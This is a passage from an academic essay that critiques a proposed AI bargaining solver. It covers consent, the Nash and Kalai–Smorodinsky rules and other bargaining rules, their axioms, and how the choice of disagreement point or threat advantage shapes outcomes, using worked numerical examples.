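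One objection is that nobody could give informed consent to a policy too complicated to understand, so accurately predicting what people would say if they understood it might respect them more than a confused "yes". But people can consent to a procedure before they know its result. Stark notes that someone who promises a friend a lift to the airport if the friend's car is still at the garage has actually consented, though to something that may never happen. A person could likewise agree to accept whatever a bargaining solver selects within certain limits, as she might accept an arbitrator's decision. The limits would have to be clear enough for her to know what she was risking, and she would need the power to refuse. Under these conditions, her own act would bind her, and nobody would need to treat a hypothetical agreement as a real one.

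That leaves the people whom nobody can ask, such as young children and those not yet born. They most resemble the unconscious patient, and a policy that lasts for decades may affect billions of them. But the surgeon's prediction rests on evidence about a particular woman's life and opinions before she lost consciousness. An elicitor cannot interview someone who does not exist yet, and the policy itself may influence what that person grows up to want.

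## How bargaining formulas choose, and why the choice is political

According to Premise 2, the solver's bargaining rule selects what the stakeholders would agree to under fair conditions. Economists have proposed many bargaining rules since 1950, and Dalrymple does not choose between them.

### The parts of a bargaining problem

In the standard theory, which Kıbrıs (2008) surveys in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a bargaining problem is a pair (S, d). The feasible set S contains every combination of utilities that some agreement would give the parties. Because the parties can agree to draw lots, S also contains every average of those combinations. The disagreement point d is the combination they get if they don't agree. A bargaining rule takes S and d and returns one combination from S.

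Suppose two stakeholders, A and B, are choosing among three policies. P gives A a utility of 12 and B a utility of 0, or (12, 0) for short. Q gives them (6, 4) and R gives them (0, 5). Without an agreement, both get 0. On a graph of the two utilities, the Pareto frontier is a bent line from R through Q to P. Moving from R to Q lowers B's utility by 1 and raises A's by 6, while moving from Q to P lowers B's by 4 and raises A's by another 6. Every point on the line is Pareto-optimal, so the dispute is about which point to choose.

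In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) imagined two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and fully know each other's preferences. He also assumed that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Kıbrıs similarly notes that, in bargaining theory generally, an agreement needs everyone, but any one party can bring about the disagreement outcome d by refusing. The formulas were therefore designed for people who already have a veto. If a solver applies them to people without one, it still counts what a refusal would be worth to each person, even though nobody can refuse.

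### Four rules and four answers

The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over disagreement, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂), with another factor for each additional party. In the example, Q has a product of 24, while P and R both have a product of 0. No lottery has a higher product than Q. If a lottery selects P with probability t and Q otherwise, A expects 6 + 6t and B expects 4 − 4t, so the product is 24(1 − t²), which is below 24 whenever t is above zero. Mixing in some of R also lowers the product.

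Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule that takes account of the most each party could hope for. Let m₁ and m₂ be the highest utilities the two could get from any agreement that leaves nobody below d. The rule gives both parties the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, so that (u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂), and makes that fraction as large as possible. A could hope for 12 and B for 5. The parties hold a lottery between P and Q, where t is the chance of P. Setting (6 + 6t)/12 equal to (4 − 4t)/5 gives t = 3/13. The lottery is worth about 7.38 to A and 3.08 to B, which is 8/13 of what each could have hoped for.

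The egalitarian solution gives everyone the same gain, u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂, and makes that gain as large as possible. Here that means a 5/7 chance of Q and a 2/7 chance of R, worth about 4.29 to each. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum u₁ + u₂ and so selects P, with a total of 12 against 10 for Q and 5 for R. Unlike the others, it doesn't use d, so it can leave someone worse off than with no deal.

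| Rule | Selected policy | A | B | Needs utilities that are comparable between people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Q | 6 | 4 | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 10/13 Q, 3/13 P | 7.38 | 3.08 | No |
| Egalitarian | 5/7 Q, 2/7 R | 4.29 | 4.29 | Yes |
| Utilitarian | P | 12 | 0 | Yes |

The figures for the lotteries are expected values, but each party gets the result of a single draw. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery, there is a 23 per cent chance that the draw selects P and B gets nothing. Under the egalitarian lottery, A has a 29 per cent chance of getting nothing. Nash accepted this, and wrote that a "fair bargain" might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains in the end. That is easier to defend when people have actually agreed to the draw. B could fairly object to losing if a program had accepted the lottery on B's behalf.

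### How a program finds the frontier

A real AI system has too many possible policies to list, so a program has to search for the Pareto frontier. Dalrymple would use reinforcement learning for this. Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies such problems, and Ropke (2026) shows how to split the search into a series of ordinary problems with one objective each.

Suppose the program in the example maximises A's utility plus w times B's. The best policy is P if w is below 1.5, Q if it is between 1.5 and 6, and R if it is above 6. Three training runs with w set to 1, 3 and 10 would therefore find all three policies, and the solver could construct the rest of the frontier by mixing them.

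*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that AI researchers often justify maximising a weighted sum of utilities with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Roughly, the theorem is that if a planner maximises expected social welfare and respects everyone's preferences about risky prospects, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not supply the weights, so it does not settle the choice of rule. Q, for example, maximises a weighted sum for any w between 1.5 and 6, so someone who favours Q for other reasons can find weights to match. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* adds that fixed weights are enough only if the parties share beliefs about what each policy would lead to. Dalrymple's design lets stakeholders disagree about the world model, so it may need a more general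 rule than a sum with fixed weights.

The search for options also involves judgements about fairness. Engineers usually score programs that search on behalf of several parties by averaging the scores across parties, so a program can do well by finding excellent options for one party and poor ones for another. In *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026) multiply the scores instead, as in the Nash solution. The solver can only select from the options the search has found, so a one-sided search could bias the bargain.

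Designers must also choose whether to apply the formula to expected utilities or to the utilities of each outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery has a Nash product of 22.7 if one multiplies the two expected utilities, but only 18.5 if one calculates the product for each outcome and then averages, because the product is zero whenever the draw selects P. The second calculation penalises one-sided outcomes even if everyone had a fair chance beforehand. Peng, Tian and Fain develop methods for it in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*. Two programs that differ in this choice could have the same stakeholders and the same formula and still deploy different policies.

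### What the axioms commit people to

Economists usually defend a bargaining rule by its axioms, general properties that a good rule should have. Nash proved that his solution is the only one with the following four:

- Pareto optimality: the rule always selects a Pareto-optimal outcome.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one party's utility does not change which policy the rule selects.
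- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the selected one remains, the rule still selects it.

The example shows how the proof works. Scale invariance lets us divide A's utilities by 6 and B's by 4, which turns Q into (1, 1), P into (2, 0) and R into (0, 1.25). No feasible outcome now has a total above 2. In a larger problem that allowed every division of a total of 2, the parties would be in identical positions, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would require (1, 1). The actual problem is this larger one with some options removed. Since (1, 1), which is Q, is still available, contraction independence requires the parties to keep it.

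The last step is the controversial one. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up with less when new options appear and the most the other parties could hope for stays the same. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose engineers discover a fourth policy, T, which gives A 12 and B 3. For any level of utility for A, B can now do at least as well as before, and often better. Yet the Nash solution moves from Q to T, and B drops from 4 to 3. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, B's utility rises from 3.08 to 3.57.

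However, policies that rule doesn't select can still affect its result. Its lottery in the original example uses only P and Q, but removing R from the list lowers the most B could hope for from 5 to 4, raises the chance of P from 3/13 to 1/3, and reduces B's utility from 3.08 to 2.67. People who set the agenda could therefore shift the result by adding or removing policies that nobody expects to adopt. The Nash solution can't be shifted in this way, and it still selects Q when R is removed.

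The egalitarian solution satisfies a stronger monotonicity axiom, under which nobody loses when the feasible set grows, and the utilitarian rule satisfies contraction independence, but both give up scale invariance. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti derives the Nash solution without contraction independence, using a principle of justice called Suppes–Sen dominance. Under this principle, one outcome is better than another if, possibly after people swap places, it gives everyone at least as much and someone more. Mariotti's argument may persuade someone who already wanted a fair rule, but it still relies on a form of scale invariance. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) remark in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* that none of these axioms is universally accepted.

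### Comparing one person's gains with another's

Scale invariance matters because utility has no natural unit. The utility functions these rules use represent a person's preferences among options and gambles, and they still represent the same preferences if we multiply every number by three. So B's utilities of 0, 4 and 5 could equally be written as 0, 12 and 15.

Writing them that way doesn't change the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. But the utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum, now selects Q, with a total of 18, instead of P. The egalitarian solution changes from a lottery between Q and R to one with a 2/3 chance of Q and a 1/3 chance of P. This gives both parties 8 on the new scale, but in B's old units that is only 2.67, down from 4.29. The larger numbers therefore help B under the utilitarian rule and hurt B under the egalitarian rule, although B's preferences haven't changed.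 Both rules make sense only if one unit means the same for both parties, and somebody has to decide how to establish that.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, try to avoid the problem by borrowing from elections, where voters can rank candidates without stating how much they like each one. No one could rank every policy of an AI system, so they describe each policy by how often it would take each action in each situation. The set of all policies then forms a geometric body with a volume, and a policy's rank for each person is the fraction of that volume taken up by policies the person likes less. One of their rules adds up everyone's ranks, like a Borda count, in which candidates get points for their position on each ballot. Another, quantile fairness, chooses the policy that makes the lowest rank anyone gives it as high as possible. They prove that there is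 always some policy that every person prefers to at least 37 per cent of the alternatives, however many people there are.

One experiment tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. The people affected cared about different warehouses and stated their losses on different scales. In the version with five people who each cared about one warehouse, quantile fairness produced a Gini index (a measure of inequality, where 0 is perfect equality) of 0.02, compared with 0.44 for maximising the sum of utilities and 0.29 for maximising the lowest utility. This is good evidence that summing utilities goes wrong when the scales are arbitrary. The evidence would be weaker if the scales carried real information, for instance if an accident at one warehouse really did hurt somebody ten times as much.

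The result also depends on how the modellers describe the options. For P, Q and R, quantile fairness selects a lottery with about a 12 per cent chance of P and otherwise Q, which is yet another answer to the same problem. Each party prefers this lottery to about 62 per cent of all possible lotteries. If the modellers list R twice, as two actions with identical effects, the share of lotteries to which A prefers Q rises from 50 to 75 per cent, while B's share falls from 80 to 64. B's share is now the lower of the two, so the rule mixes Q with R instead of P to raise it. The redundant entry alone makes B better off and A worse off.

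Gupta and colleagues go further and use no utility values. Their procedure starts from a provisional option, asks each party which way they would like to change it, and moves in a combination of these directions, giving more influence to parties who are further from their favourite option. A mediator can do all this by asking whether a given change would be an improvement. But comparing those distances still requires a scale, though one for policies rather than people's satisfaction. Some extra information of this sort is unavoidable. Kıbrıs reports a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley that, for two parties and infinitely many alternatives, a rule that takes only S and d as inputs and uses only the order of each person's preferences must either make one party a dictator or always select disagreement.

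### How caution reduces a party's share

Scale-invariant rules avoid comparisons between people, but they rely heavily on each person's attitude to risk. Suppose A and B are dividing one unit of electricity, and get nothing if they fail to agree. A's utility is A's share, x, and B's is the square root of B's share, √(1 − x). The square root makes B risk-averse, so B would be as happy with a quarter of the electricity for certain as with a coin toss for all or nothing, since √0.25 is 0.5. A would need half for certain to be as happy as with the coin toss.

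The Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x), which gives A two thirds and B, the risk-averse party, one third. If B were as tolerant of risk as A, each would get half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives B slightly more, 0.38. Under both rules, a party generally does better as its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

This is plausible as a description of haggling, because people who are afraid of losing a deal tend to give way. It is much harder to see why it is fair. B may want the electricity as badly as A does and have as good a claim to it. A household without savings has good reason to avoid gambles that a rich household can afford, so the formula could give it a smaller share because it is poor. The formula also gives cautious people a reason to hide their caution.

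### Forecast or arbitration

According to Kıbrıs, a bargaining rule can be either a forecast of what rational bargainers would settle on or a prescription, like the award of an arbitrator whom the parties have asked for a good compromise. A forecast is right if people really reach that outcome, while a prescription must be defended as fair. Premise 2 is about what people *would* agree to, so it seems to need a forecast, but the words "under fair conditions" mean that the rule's fairness must be defended too.

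The best argument for the Nash solution as a forecast comes from a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two people take turns proposing how to divide a cake. A slice in the next round is worth only δ times as much to them as the same slice now, where δ is slightly less than 1. Suppose whoever makes the offer can keep a share x. The other person could refuse, make the next offer and keep x then, but that would be worth only δx now. The proposer therefore offers exactly δx, and the other person accepts. Since x + δx = 1, the proposer keeps 1/(1 + δ), which is 52.6 per cent if δ is 0.9 and 50.3 per cent if it is 0.99.

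In 1986 Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky connected this game to the Nash solution. In the general version, A's offer gives B δ times what B would get from B's own offer, and the same holds with the roles reversed, so the two offers have the same product of utilities. As the parties become more patient, the offers move closer together on the frontier, and they can meet only where the product is highest. In the example, very patient bargainers would end up close to Q.

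This result depends on the two being equally patient. If A loses 1 per cent of the cake's value with each round of delay, B loses 2 per cent, and A makes the first offer, A gets about two thirds. A country that is already losing land to the sea can't wait as long as one that isn't, so an accurate forecast of their negotiation would give it a smaller share. If fair conditions require us to ignore such differences, we have to decide which differences are unfair, and Rubinstein's model gives us no way to do that.

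Evidence on how people bargain also casts some doubt on the forecast. *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (2020) reports experiments in which people's behaviour supported efficiency, symmetry, contraction independence and monotonicity but contradicted scale invariance, which both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions require. A significant fraction of the results also violated individual rationality, the requirement that nobody should do worse than under disagreement. These findings make it risky to assume that a standard formula predicts what stakeholders would accept, although governments with expert negotiators may bargain differently from laboratory subjects.

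In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) tried to show that the forecast and the fair award are the same. He treats justice as a rational disposition to cooperate, and asks what joint strategy people would choose in an ideal bargain. Each person first claims as much as possible, and then they make concessions. A person's relative concession is the share of their greatest possible gain that they give up. According to Gauthier, rational people will choose the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible, a principle he calls minimax relative concession.

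With two parties, this gives the same outcome as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. At Q, A gives up half of its greatest possible gain and B only a fifth, so A can complain of conceding more. In the lottery with a 3/13 chance of P, each gives up 5/13. If Gauthier were right that rational people with no prior interest in fairness would agree to this outcome, the rule would be exactly what the solver needs, because the solver's output would be both an accurate prediction and a fair award.

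But Rubinstein's bargainers are also rational, and they end up near Q. A's opening claim to 12 has little effect on their negotiation, because A has no way to get 12 if B refuses. Only someone who already thinks that concessions should be proportional would feel obliged to give A more because of that claim. That is a reasonable view about fairness, but it makes Gauthier's solution depend on a principle of fairness, when he wanted it to follow from rationality.

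### What utilities leave out

All the standard rules share an assumption that critics call welfarism. If two negotiations have the same feasible set and the same disagreement point, a rule must treat them the same way, whatever they are about. B's utility of 4 from policy Q might represent clean drinking water or a boating lake, and the Nash solution would select Q in both cases. It would still select Q if a treaty had given B the river, or if A had spent twenty years cleaning it up. Needs, rights and desert can affect the result only by changing somebody's utility.

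The economist John Roemer attacked bargaining theory mainly for its welfarism in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986). He concluded that principles of justice have to consider which goods people are dividing as well as how much satisfaction the goods produce. His later book, *Theories of distributive justice*, criticises the theory for ignoring information about resources and preferences. Taking account of richer information creates a particular problem for a solver. According to *Justice for the symbolically inclined*, Times Higher Education's review of the book, the Nash solution is then no longer the only one that satisfies the axioms, and Roemer doubts that any short list of appealing axioms would single out another.

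Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, disputes other parts of Roemer's argument but agrees with this criticism, using religion as an example. People share an interest in being able to practise their faith, which supports a claim to protection from discrimination and to opportunities for worship. But someone whose religion makes her feel guilty has no claim to compensation for her low utility, and it would be odd for her to want any, since she accepts the religion's burdens because she believes in it. A solver that takes only utilities as input cannot distinguish her guilt from another person's hunger.

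Defenders of the solver can reply that stakeholders could include needs and rights in the preferences they report, so that a policy that violates a treaty gets a low utility from everyone who cares about treaties. That helps, but it turns a right into one more thing to bargain for. If B has a right to the water, B should not have to give something up to keep it. Defenders could also remove unacceptable policies before the bargaining starts, as Dalrymple would do with his guarantee that everyone keeps at least their previous standard of living. This answers Roemer better, but defenders who rely on it concede that part of what makes the outcome fair has to come from outside the bargain, from whoever decides which rights the model will protect.

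### Who chooses the rule?

If no rule is right for every purpose, people have to choose one. But A and B can work out what each of the four rules would give them. A prefers the utilitarian rule, followed by Kalai–Smorodinsky, Nash and the egalitarian rule, and B ranks them in the opposite order. Their argument about formulas therefore repeats their argument about policies, and people would also have to choose a method of settling it.

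Applying a bargaining rule to the choice of rule leaves the disagreement in place or widens it. Given the four outcomes in the table and lotteries over them, the Nash solution selects the Nash outcome, the egalitarian solution selects the egalitarian outcome, and the utilitarian rule selects P again. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not select its own original outcome. B can get at most 4.29 from these options instead of 5, so the rule selects a lottery that gives A 7.81 and B 2.79.

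The same difficulty arises between machines. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) argues that typical learning algorithms designed to promote cooperation fail in bargaining problems when the agents can have different norms about which cooperative outcome is right, even if all of them are willing to cooperate.

People might settle part of the choice by agreeing on axioms first, since it is easier to be impartial about abstract principles than about policies. Few would object to Pareto optimality, and most would accept symmetry between parties of equal standing. But Nash's list and the Kalai–Smorodinsky list share three axioms and differ only in the fourth, and in the example the choice of the fourth axiom is worth 0.92 to B. Parties with competent economists would know this before they voted on the axiom. Even people who wanted to be impartial would have to weigh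 one strange result, in which B loses from a new opportunity, against another, in which a policy that nobody adopts affects the outcome.

A vote on the rule would at least be a real decision, and it would settle the matter for those who had agreed to be bound by it, although the result would depend on who could vote and how much each vote counted. But for a stakeholder who opposed both the voting procedure and its result, the solver would still be using somebody else's rule. Its output would then be what the majority's formula selects, which is not the claim in premise 2.

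Another suggestion is to choose the rule before people know their place in society. Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone, and argued that she would maximise average utility. In the example she would choose P, because its average is 6 and Q's is 5. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* points out that a very risk-averse observer would come close to maximising the position of the worst-off, which here means choosing the egalitarian outcome. The disagreement about rules then becomes a disagreement about how cautious the observer should be. She also has to compare being A with being B. If B's utilities are 0, 12 and 15, the averages change and she prefers Q.

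Eric van Damme's 1986 model, which Kıbrıs describes, offers a more ingenious way to settle a dispute about rules. Each of two parties names a bargaining rule. If the rules conflict, the parties rule out every outcome that gives either of them more than its own rule awards it, then apply both rules to the outcomes that remain. They repeat this as long as the rules conflict. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both to name the Nash solution. The model shows that parties can settle a dispute about rules once they have accepted a procedure for doing so. But they must first accept van Damme's game as that procedure, and a party that expects to do badly under the Nash solution has no reason to accept it.

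Parties may be able to limit the damage from a dispute without settling it. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies changes to the way agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Roughly, the parties make conflict less destructive but commit to bargaining as if it were still as destructive as before. They do not need to agree on what a fair deal is. This would be valuable if negotiations over a powerful AI broke down, but the solver would still need another way to select a policy.

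The most promising reply relies on real uncertainty about the future. People who expect to use a rule many times, sometimes in A's position and sometimes in B's, may sincerely agree on it because they can't tell whom it will favour. Clubs and parliaments adopt rules of procedure in this way. If each deployment lasted a week, as in Kolly and Segerie's example, stakeholders might accept a bargaining rule for a similar reason, provided that the same people did not lose every time. A single deployment lasting several decades would give them no such reason, since everyone could calculate in advance what the formula would give them. If stakeholders had actually adopted a rule, their own decision would bind them, and the solver's defenders would no longer need premise 2.

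## The disagreement point: what happens if no one agrees

The examples so far gave A and B zero utility each if they failed to agree. Premise 3 is that the solver's fallback, the outcome if no one agrees, is fair. Changing the fallback can change the bargain more than changing the formula does. Dalrymple's 2022 post does not specify a fallback. In the explanation by Kolly and Segerie, he says the result should be better for everyone than the status quo. He is comparing it with a forecast that includes an AI race, but other comparisons are possible.

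### Six possible fallbacks

| Fallback | What each party gets without a deal | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Today's world, frozen | What it has now | Elicitors, who ask people how they value their present situation |
| The forecast | Whatever the world model predicts, including any AI race | Modellers |
| An idle AI | What follows if the system exists but takes no action | Modellers |
| Equal shares | The same amount of some resource, or the same chance of getting its way | Designers or representatives |
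| Rights | A guaranteed minimum | Representatives who set the agenda |
| Threats | What remains after each party carries out its most effective threat | Modellers, who simulate the conflict |

Half of these are predictions. Nobody can observe what would have happened without an agreement, so the modellers would have to calculate it before anyone bargained. Stakeholders would see a version of this forecast in Dalrymple's review process, but only after the solver had selected a policy.

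A forecast of what would happen without an agreement is easy to confuse with a baseline in which the AI does nothing. Ammann wants safety specifications that can limit the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", which is a sensible way to find out what a system itself causes. But that baseline is a strange fallback for a negotiation, because the coalition and its restraint would still be in place if the AI were merely idle. If talks collapsed, laboratories and governments that had paused their own projects would probably restart them.

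Using today's world as the disagreement point avoids having to predict a race, but people can't keep the world as it is. This choice may also make agreement impossible. If A and B now have utilities of 7 and 4, no lottery over P, Q and R gives both of them that much, so the Nash solution doesn't exist. A list of rights can fail in the same way if it guarantees more than any policy can deliver. Using equal shares requires deciding what to divide equally. For A and B, one version is a coin toss between their favourite policies, P and R, which gives A an expected utility of 6 and B 2.5.

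Real proposals tend to use a forecast of what would happen without an agreement as the disagreement point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades. It accepts that the agreement creates some pathways to authoritarian rule, but considers that risk greater on the current trajectory. A government more optimistic about the current trajectory could conclude that the same treaty would leave it worse off.

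### Changing only the fallback

Suppose A owns a leading AI laboratory and would get 4 by going ahead alone, while B would still get nothing. Only d changes from the previous example, from (0, 0) to (4, 0). For a lottery that selects P with probability t and Q otherwise, the Nash product is now (6 + 6t − 4) × (4 − 4t), which is largest when t is 1/3. A's expected utility rises from 6 to 8 and B's falls from 4 to 2.67.

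For any fallback (d₁, d₂), the best lottery over P and Q has t = (2d₁ − 3d₂)/24, if that value lies between 0 and 1. Each unit added to A's fallback therefore raises A's payoff in the bargain by half a unit and lowers B's by a third of a unit. The table applies the Nash solution to several fallbacks, including a threat by A that comes up again below.

| Fallback (A, B) | Nash solution | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
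| Nothing for either (0, 0) | Q | 6 | 4 |
| A can go ahead alone (4, 0) | 2/3 Q, 1/3 P | 8 | 2.67 |
| Coin toss between P and R (6, 2.5) | 13/16 Q, 3/16 P | 7.13 | 3.25 |
| A threatens B (−2, −6) | 5/12 Q, 7/12 P | 9.5 | 1.67 |
| Shared catastrophe (−100, −100) | P | 12 | 0 |
| Catastrophe, milder for B (−100, −50) | Q | 6 | 4 |
| Catastrophe, much milder for B (−100, −10) | R | 0 | 5 |

Depending on the fallback, any policy can win, and B's share can range from nothing to the most B could get. Whoever sets the fallback can therefore decide the outcome without changing the list of policies, anyone's preferences among them, or the formula.

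A's 4 may not belong in the disagreement point. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, whose 1986 paper connected haggling to the Nash solution, distinguished what the parties get while they are still arguing from what one of them could get by walking out. Suppose both get 0 while they argue, and A can leave at any time and take 4. Q already gives A 6, so A would lose by leaving, and patient bargainers still settle near Q. The option to leave changes the bargain only if it is worth more than 6. If it were worth 7, A would get 7 and B 3.33. In a laboratory experiment that Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton published in 1989, this account predicted people's bargains better than the rule that gives each party its outside option and splits the rest.

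A modeller would therefore have to describe what happens while the parties negotiate, as well as what happens if talks break down. An AI race that might end in disaster during the negotiations belongs in the disagreement point, because each further day of talks exposes both sides to that risk.

### Why a catastrophe turns the bargain into a weighted sum

The result for the shared catastrophe looks perverse. A and B face the same terrible loss, and the formula gives all the benefits of avoiding it to A. The algebra explains why. Write the fallback as (−L₁, −L₂), where L₁ and L₂ are the parties' losses. The Nash product is then

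(L₁ + u₁)(L₂ + u₂) = L₁L₂ × [1 + u₁/L₁ + u₂/L₂ + u₁u₂/(L₁L₂)].

When the losses are much larger than anything the policies offer, the last term hardly matters. For Q with losses of 100, the three terms after the 1 are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.0024. Maximising the product is then almost the same as maximising u₁/L₁ + u₂/L₂, a weighted sum in which each party's weight is the inverse of its loss.

If the parties would lose equal amounts, their utilities get equal weight, so the Nash solution behaves like the utilitarian rule and selects P, which has the highest total, 12. If B would lose only 50, B's utility counts double, and Q wins with a weighted total of 14, against 12 for P and 10 for R. If B would lose only 10, B's utility counts ten times as much, and R wins. The more a party would lose in the catastrophe, the less weight its preferences get in choosing how to avoid it. A low-lying country could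 therefore get a smaller share than a mountainous one, and a billionaire with a bunker could get a larger share than either.

An older account of bargaining leads to the same result. The economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested in 1930 that the party less willing to risk a breakdown will concede, and Harsanyi later showed that this leads to the Nash solution. Suppose A insists on P and B on Q. A would lose 6 by giving in, so A prefers to hold out as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 6/112, or 5.4 per cent. B would hold out only below 4/104, or 3.8 per cent. A therefore gets P because A is willing to accept a higher risk of a catastrophe that would kill them both.

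The catastrophe does not have to be certain or especially large for this to happen. If both sides face an equal expected loss of L, the chance of P in the winning lottery is L/24, so B's share shrinks as L grows and disappears once L reaches 24. A one-in-ten chance of an outcome worth −240 to each party is enough. This is a problem for a world model that uses credal sets. If the modellers can't tell whether the expected loss is near 0 or above 24, the bargain could lie anywhere from Q to P, and a solver that cautiously assumed the worst for both would leave B with nothing. Because a worse forecast would favour A over B, they could argue about the forecast just as they argued about the formula.

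Other rules are less sensitive to the fallback. With a shared loss of 100, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A 8.88 and B 2.08, which is still one unit worse for B than with a fallback of zero. The egalitarian solution doesn't change, because an equal loss adds the same amount to both parties' gains. But calling the losses equal requires comparing A's units with B's.

A very low fallback also makes it easy to meet Dalrymple's promise that the bargain will be better for everyone than the status quo, because almost any policy is better than a catastrophe. With a fallback of zero, the promise rules out P because B would gain nothing from it, and R because A would gain nothing. With a fallback of −100, all three policies meet the promise, and so would a policy that gave A 12 and left B at −90. The Nash solution would not select that policy, but the promise gives B no protection against it.

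### Paying people for the harm they could do

A party can also deliberately worsen the other's fallback. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's earlier theory to situations in which the parties can threaten each other. Each party first names the action it will take if they fail to agree. Together, the threats fix the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from that point. A threat is worth making if it improves the final bargain for the party making it, even if carrying it out would hurt that party.

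In the example, suppose A can do something that would lower A's utility by 2 and B's by 6. A doesn't want to do it, but if the fallback becomes (−2, −6), the chance of P rises to 7/12, A's expected utility rises from 6 to 9.5, and B's drops to 1.67. Starting from a fallback of zero, A gains from any moderate threat in which B's loss would be more than two thirds of A's.

Nash's account is weak where A would rather not carry out the threat when the time comes, because B may then not believe it. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gave his solution a firmer basis and extended the reasoning to parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, for whom enforcing threats is much less of a problem. States that will be neighbours for centuries fit that description better than two strangers do.

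A bargaining solver with this kind of fallback would reward threats that nobody had made. The modellers would calculate what each party could do to the others, so a government with a large arsenal would get better terms without threatening anyone. Stakeholders who foresaw this would have a reason to acquire new ways to harm one another before the modelling began. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* looks for fallback points that would weaken this incentive, but presents them as promising options for a problem that is still open. One natural idea is to count only what each party would do for its own benefit if talks failed. This would exclude A's threat, since carrying it out would leave A worse off by 2, but not an AI race, since the racers expect to benefit from racing.

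Philosophers have argued about threat advantage since they first took up bargaining theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem of ethics. His *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955) arbitrates between two neighbours who disturb each other with their music. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. Each would most like to play alone, but Matthew would rather have both of them play at once than neither, while Luke would rather have silence. If they can't agree, Matthew can play anyway, and the noise will bother Luke more than it bothers Matthew. Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

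Rawls objects to this result in *A Theory of Justice*. Matthew gets extra evenings because he tolerates noise, which has nothing to do with what he deserves. If he played the drums and didn't care whether Luke was playing, the same reasoning would let him play whenever he liked. Rawls concludes that bargaining theory needs a morally acceptable starting point, and he designed the original position to supply one. A defender of the solver who accepts this reply can no longer let the parties' actual preferences and powers determine the fallback. Somebody has to choose it on moral grounds before the bargaining starts.

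James Buchanan, an economist who studied constitutions, took the opposite view in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He starts from anarchy, in which people produce goods, steal them and defend them until nobody can gain by dividing their effort differently. The resulting holdings, which he calls the natural distribution, reflect strength as well as work. People then agree to disarm because they all gain by no longer having to fight. The terms may be extremely unequal, and Buchanan allows that they might include something like slavery. An advantage of this baseline is that it doesn't assume any rights. People might also keep to the agreement, since nobody strong enough to overturn it has a motive to do so, but the weak are given no reason to think it fair.

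Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, puts a limit on what a weaker party can get from such a bargain. The paper concerns humans and AI systems, but the arithmetic applies to any two parties dividing resources. Suppose the stronger party could produce a fraction θ of its full output without the other's cooperation, and would lose a fraction γ in a conflict. If it cares only about its own output, it will never accept a deal that gives the other party more than 1 − θ + γ of the resources. A coalition that could achieve 80 per cent of its aims alone, and would lose 5 per cent in a conflict, will therefore give up at most a quarter. Mohseni also distinguishes the disagreement point from what each party would have had if the two had never met. When one side can harm the other, the weaker side's disagreement point may be lower than this, and a deal that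 both accept can leave the weaker side worse off than if they had never met.

This constrains any voluntary coalition, even one with a fair baseline. But the solver could use realistic forecasts as a floor without also using them as the starting point for dividing the gains. Suppose the designers start from (0, 0) and then check that no party gets less than it could secure alone. If A can get 4 alone, Q passes the check, and B keeps 4 instead of 2.67. The designers would be treating A's alternative as Binmore and his colleagues treat an exit. When the forecast is a catastrophe, every policy clears the floor, so the choice of a starting point has to rest entirely on a view about fairness.

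### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier tried to find a starting point between Rawls's and Buchanan's. In *Morals by Agreement* he argues that rational people would not keep an agreement that grew out of coercion. He imagines slave owners who spend a great deal on guards and whips, and who offer to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides would be better off. But once free, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, because they only found the terms attractive while they were under threat of violence.

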